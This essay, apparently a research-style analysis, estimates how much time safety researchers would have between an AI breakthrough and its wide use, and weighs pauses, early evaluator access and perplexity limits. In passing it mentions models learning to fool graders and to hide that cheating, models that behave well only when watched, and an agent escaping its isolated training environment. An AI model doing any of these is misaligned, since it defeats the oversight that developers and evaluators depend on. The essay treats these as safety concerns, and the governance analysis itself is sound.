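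Reward hacking may get more attention than adversarial examples did because it costs developers money directly. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that each training task uses about $2,400 of computing, and a model that learns to fool the grader wastes that computing. Customers also notice when an agent fakes its work. But these incentives are strongest for cheating that somebody can detect, and a developer that trains only against the cheating it catches could end up with a model that is better at hiding its cheating.

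## How much time would a future breakthrough leave for safety work?

A new method that needed its own data centres might give outside safety researchers about two years between learning of it and its large-scale use. A method that ran on chips developers already have might give them a month. If it needed very little computing, people could be using it before outsiders knew it existed. These estimates are based on the delays in the earlier cases, and they depend heavily on how long a developer keeps a result to itself.

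### Adding up the stages

Suppose the clock starts on the day a developer first knows that a method works. The lead time for everyone else is then

L = I + B + T + D − P,

where I is the time until someone commits enough money, B is the build time, T is the time needed to train a large system, D is the time from the end of training to large-scale use, and P is the private interval. The first four terms cover the whole path from discovery to mass use, and outsiders miss the first P months of it.

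| Stage (months) | Needs new data centres | Runs on existing chips | Needs little computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Building | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Training | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Deployment | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 34 | 9 | 2 |
| Less the private interval | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Lead time | 26 | 1 | −6 |

Most of these figures come from earlier cases. Seven months passed between ChatGPT's release and the first billion-dollar commitment that clearly followed it. Amazon's Indiana site took eighteen months to reach its first use at scale. Google trained LaMDA in about two months, and OpenAI announced GPT-4 seven months after it finished training. OpenAI had reportedly been working on reasoning models for at least eight months before it showed o1. The one-month figures in the last column are guesses. If thousands of groups could afford a method, the least patient of them would determine how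 soon it was used.

A negative lead time has already occurred on a small scale, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot ran on GPT-4 for five weeks before outsiders learned which model it was. A laboratory could also use a method on a huge scale for its own research without telling anyone.

If a method first becomes public as a finished product, the private interval is as long as all the other stages combined. The lead time is then zero, even if the developer spent three years developing the product.

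Researchers who need a model's weights might also get little use from the 26 months in the first column. They waited 23 months for a downloadable model that matched GPT-3, and the same wait would leave them three months. The time could be shorter if stages overlap, as when Microsoft paid for the computer that trained GPT-3 before anyone had shown that so large a model would be useful. Failed experiments would make it longer.

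### Has the slow part already happened?

*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander's May 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, implies that a future breakthrough could skip the first column. Alexander answers people who think large language models can never match human abilities and conclude that the danger is remote. He grants the premise for the sake of argument and asks how long they should expect to wait for another idea as important as the transformer.

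Alexander's estimate uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years will probably last about t more. In the version that fits his numbers, the chance of waiting more than r years is t/(t + r). The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for another advance that large is nine years. The chance of waiting more than three years is 9/(9 + 3), or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance of such an advance within three years. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, there is a 25% chance within about five years.

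The same formula gives a 25% chance that the next idea as important as the transformer will take more than 27 years, so the formula is mostly a reason not to be confident either way. Alexander expects the actual wait to be shorter, because the field has far more researchers than it used to and AI systems will increasingly do research too.

He notes that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and says that developers spent most of that time scaling up, which they have now done. If someone invented a new method in 2030, any leading laboratory willing to bet on it could quickly give it enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain.

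The dates only partly support this. ChatGPT came out 65 months after the transformer paper, but OpenAI had already scaled the transformer up to GPT-3 by month 35. Much of the remaining time went into teaching the model to follow instructions and deciding to offer it to the public. Scaling didn't account for all of the first 35 months either. Google had the chips and money to build such a model but saw no reason to, which suggests that having the chips isn't enough until someone is persuaded to use them.

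Reasoning models fit his argument better, because OpenAI increased its reasoning compute tenfold within seven months without waiting for new investors. But reasoning training improved models that developers already had. A method that replaced the transformer would have to start from scratch, and developers would probably want small trials showing that results improve with size before giving it most of their chips.

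A method could also need more compute than anyone has. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, developers would have to wait almost three years to use a method that needed 100 times as much compute as today's largest training run.

Alexander adds that laboratories won't risk a new method while scaling up the present one still works. If scaling stopped working, he expects a few months of confusion while they tried proposals they already had. In that case the next breakthrough may already be public, and safety researchers could start on it today if they knew which proposal it was. Researchers in 1989 likewise didn't know that convolutional networks would be a breakthrough.

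### A breakthrough that needs hardly any computing

The last column of the table is close to what Steven Byrnes expects. He is a safety researcher who thinks future AI will learn much as the brain does. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that large language models will never reach superintelligence, meaning AI much better and faster than people at essentially everything. He expects another kind of AI to reach it, and to need "frighteningly little" computing to train. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a system as capable as a person.

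Byrnes thinks that once such a method does anything impressive, it will take perhaps 0 to 30 more person-years of research to reach superintelligence. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the same progress takes millions of person-years, and AI systems would have to do most of the work.

If work divides evenly, n people can finish p person-years of work in 12 × p/n months. GPT-3's core team of 25 would need about 14 months for 30 person-years of work. A team of 100 would need less than four months, and the 11 people who built Meta's OPT-175B would need almost three years. The large team would probably be slower than this estimate, because in research some experiments usually can't start until others finish. AI assistants could speed up all three teams. At the bottom of Byrnes's range, team size wouldn't matter, because the system would already be close to superintelligent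 when it first looked interesting.

His main evidence is the human cortex. He describes it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm, built from about 100 million repeating units, whose workings nobody understands. Humans invented both farming and rockets with the same brain design, which is simple enough to fit in a small genome. A fairly simple and very powerful way to learn must therefore exist.

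Byrnes answers four objections:

- **Someone would have found it by now, given the profits.** This is the kind of argument Paul Christiano made against Yudkowsky. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where the potential profit is large, but names a few ideas that could have come much earlier, such as wheels on suitcases. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics that was still open when he wrote, despite a prize of $1 million.
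- **Language models will get there first.** He simply disagrees, and expects everyone to find out soon.
- **It would be just another kind of machine learning.** He replies that learning algorithms can differ enormously, both in how much computing they need and in how likely they are to scheme and deceive.
- **AI agents will discover the new method, so it will be part of a gradual speed-up.** He expects language models to help only as earlier research tools did, and adds that the world after the discovery worries him more than the question of who makes it.

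Byrnes's mathematical example is now out of date. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) describes the solution as written by AI. This supports his answer to the first objection, because a problem that had been open since 1859 was suddenly solved. It weakens his answer to the last objection, because earlier research tools did not write proofs of that kind, so it seems quite possible that language models will find the next method themselves.

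The cortex is good evidence that a better learning algorithm exists. It is much weaker evidence about how much work separates a crude version from a superhuman one, and Byrnes presents his estimate of 30 person-years as a guess. None of the methods in the earlier cases developed that fast. Even RLHF, which cost very little to try, took almost five years to reach InstructGPT, largely because it needed a large language model to work on. Byrnes would reply that all of those methods depended on scale and that the algorithm he envisions wouldn't.

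### When AI speeds up the research

Byrnes's scenario is a sudden jump to a different method. In a 2023 report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson modeled the opposite case, in which developers reach human-level AI by improving and enlarging what they already have. He estimated how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Automating the first 20% would add roughly $10 trillion a year to the world economy if companies used AI wherever it was profitable.

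The model's central quantity is effective compute:

effective compute = software quality × computation per dollar × dollars spent on the largest training run.

If better algorithms let a developer train the same model with half the computation, software quality has doubled, and so has the effective compute from the same hardware. Davidson's best guess is that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, though he considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. With people doing all the research, he expects effective compute to grow about threefold a year on average, so a 10,000-fold increase would take about eight years.

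The full model adds AI's effects on its own progress. AI takes over part of the research on algorithms and chips, and the extra income it generates pays for larger training runs. Investors also begin to spend faster once AI can automate about 6% of cognitive tasks. With Davidson's best-guess settings, these effects shorten the eight years to about five.

He then ran the model many times with settings drawn at random from the plausible ranges. The median was three years, with a 10% chance of less than ten months and a 10% chance of more than twelve years. The median is lower than five years partly because some of the random settings make human-level AI fairly easy to train, in which case the gap between 20% and 100% can't be very large. After allowing for things the model leaves out, Davidson kept the three-year median but widened the range to four months to 20 years.

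Effective compute has since grown much faster than he assumed. Later estimates put the growth at about twelvefold a year, which would close a 10,000-fold gap in less than four years even if AI did none of the research. Using those growth rates, and assuming AI could already automate a few percent of AI research by late 2024, moves the model's date for full automation from about 2040 to around 2030.

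Recent forecasts are even shorter. On November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues). It forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Such an AI would be so good that a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

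The biggest influence on the forecast was an estimate by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused around 80% of the speed-up. The forecasters conclude that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is consistent with 2^0.8. At that rate, research that used to take a year would take about seven months.

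Their simple extrapolations of the trend give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027.

OpenAI's measurements also suggest that progress has sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined how well 13 OpenAI models predicted text from the company's code. The models' error, measured as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. These rates come from a fit to few models, tested on one company's code, so they could easily change as more results come in.

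The forecasts have changed a great deal. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The group's model had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR's estimate now implies, and the forecasters warn that they wrote the November update in a hurry. Because the model was so wrong, it isn't a dependable guide to the following year, though its error was to forecast progress that was too slow.

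Faster research needn't reduce the amount of safety work that fits into the lead time. If AI sped up safety research by the same factor, researchers could do in seven months what used to take a year. But outside reviewers would still need time to check results, and companies and governments would still need time to negotiate, and they would have only seven months instead of a year.

### What could give researchers longer

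Davidson's model ignores delays between developing an AI system and putting it to use, some of which are long. The largest data centres take about two years to build, and local grids can't always supply enough power, as xAI found in Memphis. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 treats a slowdown before 2030 as plausible, for example if data or energy runs short.

Existing chips are also already in use. To move them to a new method, a developer has to take them from customers or from its other research, as Microsoft did when it gave scarce computing power to OpenAI instead of its own AI teams. A developer would want good evidence that the method works before doing this on a large scale.

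Adoption is slowest where mistakes do serious harm and somebody has to approve the product, most clearly in medicine. Doctors at one Texas cancer centre never trusted IBM's Watson enough to use it on patients. A new method might therefore reach chat assistants within months and hospitals years later, which would leave a long time to find the failures that matter to patients.

These delays help only with harms that depend on wide adoption. A laboratory that uses a model for its own research needs neither regulatory approval nor customers. If the danger is a model that helps build a more powerful successor, the lead time ends when internal use begins. Setting the deployment time to zero in the table's middle column changes the result from one month to minus six months.

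### What developers know now

The private interval is the term outsiders know least about. On December 5, 2026, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Their researchers had found them "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government promptly but are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't work out how long the private interval was.

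Secrecy probably made people safer in this case, because a full account of the weaknesses would have helped attackers, and the delay gives defenders time to switch to newer standards that the weaknesses don't affect. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching several years from now and have moved that up to the first half of 2027.

That protection may not last, because two companies reached similar results independently and others could do the same. American laboratories also aren't the only ones doing research, as noted in the statement itself.

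The secrecy hinders safety researchers elsewhere. They know that at least two companies have models with this ability, but they can't test those models or check what else the models can do. Both companies have also tightened security around their most capable models, which makes theft harder and may also make outside access harder.

### Research before the demonstration

The surest way to gain time for safety work is to start before anyone has shown that a new AI method works. Researchers can already work on problems that are likely to arise with almost any method, such as cheating on tests, theft of the weights, and models that behave well only when watched. They started early in this way on reward hacking, though only in games and simple simulations.

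How much early safety work helps depends on what kind of AI comes next. If developers keep building on language models, tests and monitoring tools designed for today's systems should remain partly useful. If Byrnes is right, much of that work would be aimed at the wrong kind of AI. He thinks researchers need to work out how to make brain-like AI safe well in advance, because there would be almost no time after a breakthrough. A sensible research programme would put some effort into preparing for each possibility, since nobody can yet rule out either.

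### Access to unreleased models

Letting outsiders study a model before its release shortens the private interval for those given access. In the table's middle column, someone with access from the first day would have nine months instead of one.

Anthropic has begun to try this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that the company is working with embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with roughly the same access as an employee. Amodei wants the law to require them at all leading developers. He would also require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, so that companies would no longer wait for a public release to run these checks.

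Lifland of the AI Futures Project supports these proposals, but in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he cautions that decisions to block a model will remain contested judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is immature. Evaluators with early access could find a serious problem and still be unable to prove that it justified a delay.

Access also helps only a few people. Embedded evaluators can't do the work of hundreds of researchers who download a model and publish what they find, especially if they can't discuss some findings because they must protect the developer's secrets. The evaluators would help more if developers let them publicly describe new kinds of failure without revealing the training method.

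### Waiting periods

Amodei also proposes a pause between finishing a significantly more capable model and using it to improve later ones. He suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and would let a government agency extend it. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day pause as an experiment.

Lifland estimated that if every small improvement had to wait 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, AI that fully automates AI research would arrive about two months later than otherwise, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work would arrive three and a half to five months later. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. These figures are medians of very wide ranges, and recent progress had just departed from the model's predictions.

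The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a 14-day wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely capable AI. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add a total of 84 days.

Landymore reports that Anthropic is also delaying its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment. Lifland calculates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks the true figure is a little higher. Research continues during the wait, so the later run can start with better methods.

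But a short delay in capabilities can still provide useful time. Anthropic's security staff get all six weeks to protect the weights before the model exists. In his earlier essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that developers "must make wise use of the time we gain", and by that standard a short delay with a definite task may be more valuable than a longer delay without one.

The larger disagreement is about how much time safety work needs. Amodei thinks a halt to AI development is infeasible and undesirable, and that careful choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them that small would require many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants developers to pause research while governments try to negotiate an international agreement.

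### Limits on capability

A limit on AI capability could give safety research as long as it needed to reach a definite goal. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit based on how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this ability is the main source of a model's general intelligence. Developers would agree not to pass a certain score until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example with a method that replaces reading a model's written reasoning.

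The score is log-perplexity, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A log-perplexity of 0.69 corresponds to a typical probability of one half. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear as OpenAI's models reach scores between 0.70 and 0.68, and current ways of checking their behaviour to become less reliable. At the rate of improvement since February, a developer would cross that range in under seven weeks, compared with eleven months at the earlier rate.

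Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and that a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI says it already paused training and testing of its most capable models once, in September, after an agent escaped from its isolated training environment.

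Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a leader of the original work on scaling laws, replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's scores in return and offered to work on shared measures. But he thinks perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which the score doesn't measure.

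The history of reasoning models supports Kaplan's objection. A limit on perplexity would have allowed all 18 months of progress that OpenAI reportedly got from a single pretrained model.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* tries to measure how much progress a limit on perplexity would not prevent. Among open-weight reasoning models that predicted text equally well, scores on a broad index of abilities rose 52% as fast as they did for the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If leading developers behaved similarly, capping perplexity could at best halve the speed of progress, so that six months of advances took about a year. The true effect could be smaller, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more money into other ways of improving their models.

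Scores from different companies aren't directly comparable either. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split words into many more tokens than OpenAI's do. If one model treats a word as one token and another splits it in two, the second spreads the same difficulty over two predictions and gets a lower score for each. Measuring the error per character would largely fix this if companies also used the same test text.

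A perplexity limit would help most with methods that depend on huge training runs, but those methods would probably leave the longest lead times anyway. If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence from scratch once someone had developed the method. Governments would then have to regulate people who experiment with small models and publish their code, and Byrnes thinks such regulation is so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time.
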